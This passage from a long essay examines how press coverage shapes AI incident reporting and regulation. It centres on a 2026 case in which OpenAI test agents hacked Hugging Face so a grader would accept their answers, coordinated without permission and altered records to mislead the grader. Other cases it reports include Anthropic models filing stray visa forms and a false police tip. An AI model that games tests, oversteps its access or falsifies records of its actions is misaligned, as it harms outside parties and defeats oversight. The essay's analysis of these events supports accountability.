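Scientific American also published *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) on the same day as Cameron's article. It quoted more cautious experts. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that the agent had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant the model had developed malicious goals. He said hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

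Hobbhahn's position has held up better than Woodward's. Woodward spoke five weeks before the August reports, and his description does not cover agents that altered records to mislead a grading program.

Other critics were concerned about blame. *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review column by Anika Collier Navaroli, compares the agents with a child who worked out a hotel's wifi password. Navaroli argues that humanlike language lets AI companies avoid responsibility for flaws that people designed into their systems, and that journalists who borrow it make this worse. She quotes a September reminder from the Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The AP advised reporters to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. *AI Bros Are Having a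 Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) describes an angry reaction from AI enthusiasts. In May, the stylebook had already added an entry on "AI agent" that told writers to explain what a particular agent is for, according to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026).

The practical advice is good whether or not machines can understand anything. That question is presented as settled in the reminder, but researchers still dispute it. The advice is also hard to follow strictly. METR's researchers studied the text the models produced while working through each step, and reported that the most common reason for joining the attack was "curiosity" about how the grader worked. The word is a convenient label for a pattern in that text and helps predict what similar agents will do, but it does not show that the agents felt anything.

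*AI needs a new vocabulary* (Davis, 2026) argues that humanlike language exaggerates threats. It can, but a writer who avoids it altogether may leave out the concealment, which was one of the most serious findings. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) goes too far in avoiding such language, claiming that the agents were not "cheating" or "hacking" and had followed a logical path because OpenAI had not restricted them properly. Higgins is right about the restrictions, but it is hard to describe the altered records as anything other than cheating.

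Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and said it might be the last such warning. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that such tests were normal and had gone on for years, but that models had become capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

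| Claim in the coverage | What the August reports showed |
|---|---|
| One agent, or a few, broke in | About 700 took part |
| The agents were after the test answers | They could already produce answers and wanted the grader to accept them |
| The technology had "a mind of its own" | Nearly all the effort went into passing a test that OpenAI had set |
| "Secret AI civilizations" | The agents did coordinate without permission, but OpenAI had trained them to communicate |

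OpenAI had also loosened the models' usual safeguards for the test and allowed some of them far more computation than its customers get. Later accounts that described independent societies of agents therefore left out much of what people had done to produce the behaviour. There is a strong case for alarm about the company's controls, and it doesn't depend on the agents having had ambitions of their own.

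### Two stories that shrank

Readers had some reason to be sceptical, because two well-known AI stories had turned out to be wrong. In June 2017 researchers at Facebook described chatbots they had trained to bargain over books, hats and balls. When two bots practised against each other, their messages drifted from English into repetitive phrases, because nothing in the training rewarded readable language. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training. Within weeks headlines claimed that engineers had panicked and shut down chatbots that had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called this coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible".

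The second story had even less basis in fact. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulation in which a drone killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from destroying its targets. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary of his remarks, and news outlets around the world reported the simulation as fact. Hamilton then said he had misspoken. The simulation was a thought experiment that the Air Force had never run.

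When reporters went back to the source of each of these stories, they found less than the headlines had claimed, but outsiders who read the logs of the Hugging Face incident found more than was first reported. The story was also better supported from the beginning, because the company that was broken into and the company responsible gave largely matching accounts despite their different interests. A reader who dismissed the July headlines as another story about an invented language would have been wrong about the most important facts.

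### Does alarm serve the companies?

Some critics think AI companies encourage fear because it advertises the power of their products or helps them shape regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Regulatory capture is when an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Higgins blames the panic over Hugging Face on narratives the industry promotes.

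Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the breach but argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. On 4 August, as concern about the incidents grew, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss how the government should review new models. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported no plan to publish the details. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) relayed critics' concern that the secrecy could give some companies a head start.

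Much of OpenAI's conduct suggests that it did not want to spread alarm. Hugging Face broke the news before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. OpenAI then limited what outside investigators could see and redacted parts of its own report. Axios also reported that it slowed the release of a model. The incident brought OpenAI a Senate investigation and months of hostile questions.

The claim is more convincing about wording than about alarm in general. OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer "rogue", which suggests a powerful product that acted by itself, to "OpenAI did not notice for a week", which describes a management failure. But a source with a stake in the story can still be right, as the Alar case showed.

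### Congress

Lawmakers responded within days. At a hearing in the week after OpenAI's announcement, Senator Maria Cantwell called for federal experts to lead testing of the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. A proposed Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, and six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Lieu's office. Neither bill appears to have become law.

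Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI on 31 July about the limits of its safeguards. They cited a Business Insider article headlined "The Latest OpenAI Drama Made Chinese AI the Hero". A separate letter, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), called for hearings and federal guardrails. OpenAI replied on 31 August, and Casar (2026) told the company its reply was insufficient because it had not released the logs.

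Press reports directly prompted the next letter, from Senator Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat. His office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026) credits new reporting by the New York Times. The letter's six footnotes cite METR's report, the Times, a website about the agents' messages, a discussion thread and two posts on X. Blumenthal wrote that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents calling themselves OpenAI on an abandoned German website, and suggested that the company may have known about this by June. He also asked why OpenAI gave its auditors data for only one week. The August reports had left these specific questions open, so the coverage helped oversight here even though some of the sources were informal.

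Hawley sent 16 questions the next day and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". The company replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to CyberScoop.

### Visa forms and a false police tip

*AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that Anthropic reviewed its security tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had got into outside companies' systems. In early August Meta became the third large AI developer to disclose such a breach, Nolan reported. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

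Disclosures therefore rose sharply in the autumn, but many of the events were months old. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. As with Toyota, publicity prompted reports of old incidents, so a list of announcements by date would suggest a sudden increase in misbehaviour that may not have happened.

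Anthropic's next disclosure produced the strongest federal response. On 8 October it told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. Police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported both incidents. The headline called them breaches, but a State Department official told the reporters that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems. A false tip in a murder case could still waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

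The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump had recently set up, responded on 9 October. It said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the statement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The statement had political force, but it named no penalty and created no legal duty to report. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted a charter, started a 120-day period for working out federal policy and commissioned a report on AI risks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group discussed no new laws or rules. One of its leaders was to build a system for companies to report incidents.

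It also fits some of the incidents better than others. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after finding the evidence, so a rule requiring immediate disclosure would have brought the announcement forward by at most a day. Faster detection would have helped much more. Anthropic, by contrast, discovered its incidents in late September and told the government in the second week of October.

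The group then began to consider attacks by outsiders as well. In November it discussed how to get critical industries to report cyberattacks that use AI, a month before the law behind such information-sharing was due to expire (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

The FTC, whose chairman helps lead the White House group, had already opened an inquiry. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC does not need a new AI law to act against a company for deceiving customers about safety, and neither do the state attorneys general who sued OpenAI that month over its assurances to parents.

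### Australia

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The anger was mostly about the delay. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, a duty to disclose incidents quickly would address that delay. If it found out only in September, Australia would also need a rule about how closely companies monitor their agents.

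## How AI incidents are counted and reported

No authority keeps a full record of AI incidents. Estimates of how many there are, and whether they are becoming more common, rely mostly on public databases built from news articles. Editors' choices about what to cover therefore affect the statistics as well as public opinion. A few recent laws require AI developers to report some incidents directly to governments, but none of them clearly covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

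### Databases built from news

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Anyone can submit an article through a web form. Editors review each submission and group articles about the same event into one record. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 articles in March 2025. Most contributors had submitted one article, while a handful, mainly current or former editors, had submitted hundreds, so the collection partly reflects what a few people read.

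The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also takes public submissions and has more than 2,000 entries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and group news stories. It counts hazards (potential dangers) as well as incidents. One event can appear in all three collections, so adding their totals together could count some events more than once.

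Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, modeled it on aviation's accident databases. Aviation investigators work out what failed, but news articles about AI incidents seldom contain enough technical detail for an engineer to avoid the same mistake. Companies rarely supply that detail. Since 2023 the editors have marked official responses from the companies involved, and Richards and colleagues found them for only 5.8 percent of new incidents.

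Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, because they classified reported responses in 6,893 of 9,705 entries from the three collections. But they counted lawsuits, denials and advice to users as responses, and did not check whether anyone carried out what the articles described.

### Four filters

An event is recorded in an AI incident database only if someone notices the harm and connects it to an AI system, a journalist writes about it, and the article reaches the database. The event must also fit the database's definition of an incident.

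In a hypothetical year, a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice 100 times, and hiring software wrongly rejects 10,000 qualified applicants. The chatbot's victims fall ill and have the conversation saved on their phones. The applicants get a standard rejection and usually never learn that software made the decision.

| Invented figures | Dangerous chatbot advice | Wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|
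| Events in the year | 100 | 10,000 |
| Someone notices the harm | 80% (80 left) | 10% (1,000 left) |
| They trace it to AI | 90% (72 left) | 10% (100 left) |
| An article appears and reaches the database | 50% (36 left) | 5% (5 left) |
| The event fits the definition | 100% (36 left) | 80% (4 left) |
| **Records** | **36** | **4** |

The database makes the chatbot failure look nine times as common as the wrongful rejections, although the rejections happened 100 times as often. The chatbot failure would still look more common if the rejections passed the filters eight times as often as they do here.

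Companies must report driverless-car crashes, which allows a rough check of how complete the AI Incident Database is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found 75 driverless-car incidents in the database from July 2014 to February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted about 160 crashes serious enough to report to the police in federal reports from 2021 to 2024 alone. The database therefore misses most serious crashes, even for a technology that journalists follow closely.

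Like the number of Toyota complaints, a raw count of AI incidents depends on how much AI is used and how often incidents are reported, as well as on how dangerous it is. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adds that news-based collections contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms.

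One example of how to work with such data is an estimate of how many conversations each year between American users and chatbots about suicide or self-harm ended with the chatbot encouraging it or failing to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms in those records rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Only six of the 2025 records described individual cases. Nearly all of the increase evidently came from a few broad entries, one of which used OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of distress. Recorded harm can therefore rise sharply because a company has published a figure.

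Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing the growth of harm with the growth of use, and declining to answer if plausible estimates differ more than a hundredfold. They argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out in year-to-year comparisons. But a wave of publicity changes the bias, so it no longer cancels out.

Weak data can also produce headlines. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database claimed in a blog post that fraud using deepfakes, convincing AI-made imitations of real people, was now "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, whose authors include McGregor, cites the episode as a warning about how much weight the public gives to such statements.

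### Which risks reach the news

The AI risks that the press covers also vary by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify and sort the harms in 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the largest category, but they took up a much smaller share of coverage in India and Israel than in the United States, Britain, Australia and South Africa. Within the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks.

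Outlets paid less attention to risks from how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much. The sample ends in the month that Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, so it excludes most of the coverage of chatbots and suicide.

The same researchers' *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covered 42,853 articles from 27 countries. Of its six risk categories, societal risks received the most coverage and environmental risks the least. In the researchers' other study, environmental harm belongs to the most covered category, largely because they grouped the topics differently. Both samples contain only free articles in English, so they are weak evidence of what people read in Hindi or Hebrew. The differences are still large enough to matter for a regulator who uses news-based counts to set priorities, because the counts will partly reflect the interests of the local press.

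### What companies must report

A legal duty to report AI incidents could reveal them without relying on journalists. The United States has no general federal law requiring such reports. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no breach or injured customer, may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

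California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union's AI Act has its own reporting rules. On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

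| | What counts | Who must hear | How fast | Near misses | Internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Mostly no | In part |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Essentially the same | The state | 72 hours | Mostly no | In part |
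| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Death, serious harm to health or property, disrupted critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No | Unclear |
| US federal guidance | Significant actions nobody instructed that break the operator's limits | Affected parties, the government and the public | No legal deadline | Yes | Yes |

The federal guidance has by far the widest definition of an incident but no legal force. It covers any "control incident", in which an agent breaks limits its operator set, even if no one outside the company is affected. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that Anthropic's stray visa applications would fit this definition. Cases in which an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving do not count, since the outsider instructed it.

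The laws define incidents narrowly. Late amendments to California's SB 53 limited some categories to events that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The European definition is broader, and the European Commission has advised that cybersecurity breaches count, but that advice is not binding. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI was required to report the attack.

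The deadlines are also less strict than they look, because California's runs from the day the company discovers the incident. An Anthropic model sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not notice until late September, so even a 72-hour limit would have shortened the delay by days at most. A deadline would have helped in the Australian Medicare case, where Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then sent an email to a general public inbox.

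### Why the Hugging Face hack fell below California's threshold

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

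The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require that someone was harmed. These three are theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe. For most purposes, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage.

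The remaining category, which doesn't require a victim, covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes this as an exclusion for the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording is narrower than that, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. Snow also spoke 16 days before outside investigators reported that the agents had altered records of their own actions. Someone could now argue that the category applied, although it would be hard to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

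State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim, and nobody can test it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". When no report arrives, the state cannot tell whether nothing happened, the company failed to notice an incident, or the company judged it too small to report.

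OpenAI's leaders had opposed California's SB 1047. In August, the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It had a practical reason to do so, since a company that discloses incidents voluntarily gets bad headlines that quieter competitors avoid, and requiring every company to disclose removes that disadvantage.

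### Near misses and the problem of volume

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published the most detailed set of proposals in September 2026. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments:

- require reports of near misses
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- order independent investigations of serious cases
- make it easier to establish whose agent did something
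- specify which data developers must keep
- try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly
- make developers fix the failures and share what they learn

The case for near-miss reports is that serious accidents are rare and each one shows only one way things can go wrong. Near misses are more common, so they can show which safeguards keep nearly failing. The classic example is from 1974, when an airline did not share its warning about the Dulles approach chart with other airlines.

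However, officials might receive so many reports that the few important ones would be hard to find. The federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and it also tells companies to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. If the definition were read broadly, every blocked attempt would count as a near miss, and a company running millions of agent tasks could produce thousands of reports a day.

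Sorting the reports by severity answers most of this objection. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries and discusses combining mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) had already proposed a mixed system. Under such a system, companies would report an agent's escape from its test environment within days and routine blocked attempts as quarterly totals. California already receives quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, so it has a channel for these totals. Aviation's confidential reporting system works without investigating most reports. Sorting AI incidents this way first requires a severity scale, which the federal agencies list as future work.

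### Secrecy and outside investigators

Companies object that incident reports contain trade secrets and describe weaknesses that attackers could use. SB 53 largely accommodates this objection by exempting the reports from California's public records law and requiring officials to weigh trade secrets and security before passing them on. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, but it will contain little if no incident reaches the threshold.

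Confidentiality protects companies and makes them more candid, but it leaves the public dependent on the companies' own accounts. An independent investigation can largely solve this problem, because the investigators can see everything and publish only their findings. After the Hugging Face attack, a regulator would most want to know how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how effectively the company had investigated, but according to Mission Local, the outside investigators agreed not to examine either question.

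Official investigations also give others much more to learn from. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study that identified 24 sources of risk from the Uber crash in Tempe. This was possible because federal investigators had published detailed reports, which do not exist for most events in the AI Incident Database. Investigators with the necessary skills are scarce, and many have worked for the companies concerned, so a government could investigate only the most serious cases this way.

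### Protection for early candour

The strongest objection to candid reporting is legal. Hoefer notes that a useful report describes what failed, which safeguards fell short and when engineers knew, and that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. The worry is realistic, since California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026 (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI's published account of its failures is an obvious place to look for evidence. Lawyers at other companies will probably advise them to publish less.

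Criminal law is less of a threat to the companies than consumer protection law and state lawsuits, because those can depend on what a company promised or neglected to do. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted without instructions.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours that would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Critics can fairly object that this might let a negligent company escape liability by reporting quickly. Aviation is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because its protections cover individual pilots who could lose their livelihoods over an honest mistake, whereas an AI safe harbour would protect a wealthy company that may have saved money by skipping precautions.

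A narrower version avoids most of these problems. The law could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, but victims could still sue using evidence they obtained in other ways. The protection would apply only to reports filed by a short deadline, and would end if the company had hidden something. The fines against Cruise show that regulators can punish concealment separately from the accident. Individual employees need protection too. SB 53 shields some employees who report risks, but late amendments removed contractors from its whistleblower rules.

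### Which changes would matter most

Extending the reporting duty to internal testing and to events without victims would do most to make policy depend less on headlines. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack because the victim noticed and announced it. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Under the current thresholds, officials would learn about the next such event in much the same way. Widening the definition of a reportable incident would also matter more than shortening deadlines, which don't apply to incidents outside the definition.

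Companies should also report how much they use their agents, for example in hours of operation, a requirement missing from GovAI's seven recommendations. Suppose a developer reports 10 incidents one year and 20 the next, while its agents' working hours rise from 1 million to 4 million. The rate per hour has halved even though the count has doubled. Without the hours, headlines would say that incidents had doubled, and officials would have no way to show that the rate had fallen. Waymo's safety record is persuasive largely because the company publishes its mileage.

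Independent investigation would help later, by establishing an incident's cause before lawmakers write a rule. Safe harbours would improve the content of reports, but they would add little unless the law required reporting.

None of these measures would reach every developer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) criticizes the RAISE Act for choosing which models to cover by their training cost and computing power, when the danger of an agent depends more on what it can do unsupervised and where people use it. Anyone can download and run an open model, and its developer may never learn what happened. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that open models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang also point out that some companies have reason to avoid reporting under the act, and they want the state to make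 reporting cheaper.

The news databases will remain the main public record of these incidents and of most everyday harms from AI. They are much more useful for spotting a new kind of failure than for estimating how common it is.

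## What studies of many accidents find

Case histories like the Pinto's and the 737 MAX's cannot show whether press coverage caused a rule or the accident would have led to it anyway. Worse accidents attract more reporters and give officials better reasons to act, so coverage and new rules would tend to go together even if officials ignored the news. People who already want a rule may also bring the story to reporters, as Kefauver's staff did with thalidomide.

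To separate the effects of harm and coverage, researchers need accidents that did similar harm but received different amounts of coverage for unrelated reasons. They can find these by comparing busy and quiet news days. An American network's evening newscast lasts half an hour, so an accident gets less attention on a day with bigger stories than it would on a quiet day. The date is a matter of luck, which makes the comparison a little like a randomised trial.

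### Foreign disasters and the Olympics

The best-known study of this kind, *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007), examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent aid after 19 percent of them, and the American networks' evening news covered about 10 percent.

Two storms in India illustrate the method. One killed 250 people in 1998, when there was little other news. American networks reported it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid. Another killed 278 people in May 1999, on the day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the ambassador made no declaration.

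Eisensee and Strömberg measured competition for airtime by whether a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games and by "news pressure", the number of minutes that newscasts gave to the day's top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. Neither measure was related to how many people the disasters killed or affected, as the method requires. When the top three stories took up 2.4 more minutes, a disaster was 4 percentage points less likely to get on the news and 3 points less likely to receive aid. During the Olympics, the chances of coverage and aid fell by about 5 and 6 points.

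The effect of coverage is roughly the change in aid divided by the change in coverage. For news pressure, that is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. This means that among disasters that made the news only because little else was happening, about three in four received aid because of the coverage. Using news pressure and the Olympics together gives an estimate of 68 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The Olympics alone give 110 points, which is impossible because a probability can't change by more than 100, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear.

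The estimate applies only to borderline disasters. Some disasters, like the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, would have received aid with or without television coverage, and many small ones would have received none either way. The researchers thought the average effect across all disasters was unlikely to exceed 16 points.

A busy news day might distract officials as well as journalists. Eisensee and Strömberg tested this by dropping the third of disasters that faced the most competition from other news each year, and the effect was at least as strong among the rest. This is good evidence against the distraction explanation, since a lack of other news is unlikely by itself to make officials more generous.

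Coverage also steered aid towards certain kinds of disaster. A drought had to kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that killed one, and a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a comparable pattern in 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources. Foreign coverage rose with the number of deaths, but earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

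This is indirect evidence about safety rules. The study excluded technological accidents such as plane crashes, and sending aid is much easier than writing a regulation. An ambassador's declaration initially released up to $25,000, and no industry had a reason to oppose the aid.

### Factory deaths and trade barriers

Ponzetto, Petrova and Enikolopov (2011), in *The Dracula Effect*, applied the same method to industrial accidents to study trade protection. In their theory, workers and owners notice the import barriers that protect their industry, while other voters rarely notice what those barriers cost them. News about an industry makes the public more aware of it, so they expect politicians to protect it less.

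One study matched fatal accidents at American factories in 1998 with the amount of competing news the next day, then compared non-tariff barriers, such as quotas and technical rules, across 85 groups of industries in 1999. On 16 December 1998, for instance, a conveyor killed a machine operator at a pipe-coating company, and no newspaper in the archive searched for the study reported it. The United States was bombing Iraq that week, and the House was about to impeach President Clinton. One extra accident on a quiet news day was associated with barriers about 20 percent lower than one extra accident on a busy day. Accidents in 2000 and 2001, which could not have affected barriers in 1999, showed no such pattern.

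That last check strengthens the study, but its explanation depends on a long chain of causes. The researchers did not measure actual coverage of the accidents. They had data on barriers for 85 groups in only one year, and many of those barriers were probably older than the accidents. The result suggests that coverage of an accident can affect policies unrelated to safety, but it needs to be confirmed with data from other years.

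Jetter (2017), in *Terrorism and the Media*, used deaths in disasters around the world to measure how much al-Qaeda coverage was displaced by disaster news on American television. He found that more coverage of the group led to more attacks. If he is right, news can change the number of harmful events as well as the response to them.

Studies without such lucky timing are harder to interpret. Daniel Carpenter, the FDA scholar, reported in 2002 that the agency approved drugs faster when the diseases they treated received more press coverage. This suggests that publicity can speed up approval as well as restriction. But diseases in the news may also be those for which patients most need new drugs, and statistical controls can only partly account for that.

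### Congress after five disasters

The economist Matthew Kahn (2007) asked whether members of Congress vote differently after an environmental disaster. He chose five heavily covered disasters: Love Canal, Three Mile Island, the 1984 Bhopal gas leak in India, Chernobyl and the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. He tracked members of the House of Representatives through 380 votes from 1973 to 2002, using a scorecard of important votes published by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. Fifteen of those votes concerned one of the disasters.

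Support fell, though he had expected it to rise. Members took the environmental side 5.4 percentage points less often on disaster bills than on other environmental bills in the same year. They were also about 2 points more likely not to vote, perhaps because some opponents did not want to be seen voting no.

Kahn attributes the fall in support to a change in the bills. Sponsors of disaster bills voted with the League 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 57 percent for sponsors of ordinary environmental bills. Once he took the sponsor's record into account, the fall almost disappeared. After a disaster, committed environmentalists seem to have proposed more ambitious laws than their colleagues would accept.

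Support also varied widely around the average. It was 15 points higher than usual on bills about Love Canal and 27 points lower on bills about Chernobyl. The House voted on similar proposals to raise nuclear companies' liability for accidents in 1975, before both nuclear disasters, and in 1987, after them. Among members who voted both times, 25 switched from support to opposition and five switched the other way.

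Kahn's study cannot isolate the effect of coverage because all five disasters were famous and he had no obscure ones to compare them with. The scorecard also usually leaves out nearly unanimous votes. It would probably have left out a law like the 1962 drug law, which passed unanimously, though public alarm may matter most for such laws.

Attention also faded quickly. Congressional hearings mentioned Three Mile Island 52 times in the Congress that began in 1979 and three times in the one that began in 1987.

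### Disasters that change nothing

Birkland calls disasters "potential" focusing events, because many of them never change what governments work on and nobody can tell in advance which will. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, reviews the evidence and finds that most disasters bring more critical coverage and more attention from officials. The government's agenda changes only when officials then look for ways to correct the failures that the event exposed.

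Events have more influence on policy when they are sudden and severe, or when there is a clear account of what went wrong. A single event often changes little, and policy tends to change after experience accumulates. For example, no major regulator grounded the 737 MAX until after its second crash.

Attention can also produce deadlock. School shootings in the United States dominate the news but seldom lead to legislation, because each side promotes its own account of the problem. The Exxon Valdez spill, by contrast, ended a deadlock in Congress. The two houses had disagreed about liability for oil spills since 1975, and they passed a law the year after the spill.

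DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law does not prove that anyone learned from the disaster. Many laws only give more money to existing agencies and programmes, without any review of whether these work. Counting the laws passed after accidents therefore measures legislative activity. A researcher would have to read each law to find out whether it dealt with the cause.

### Crash news and travellers

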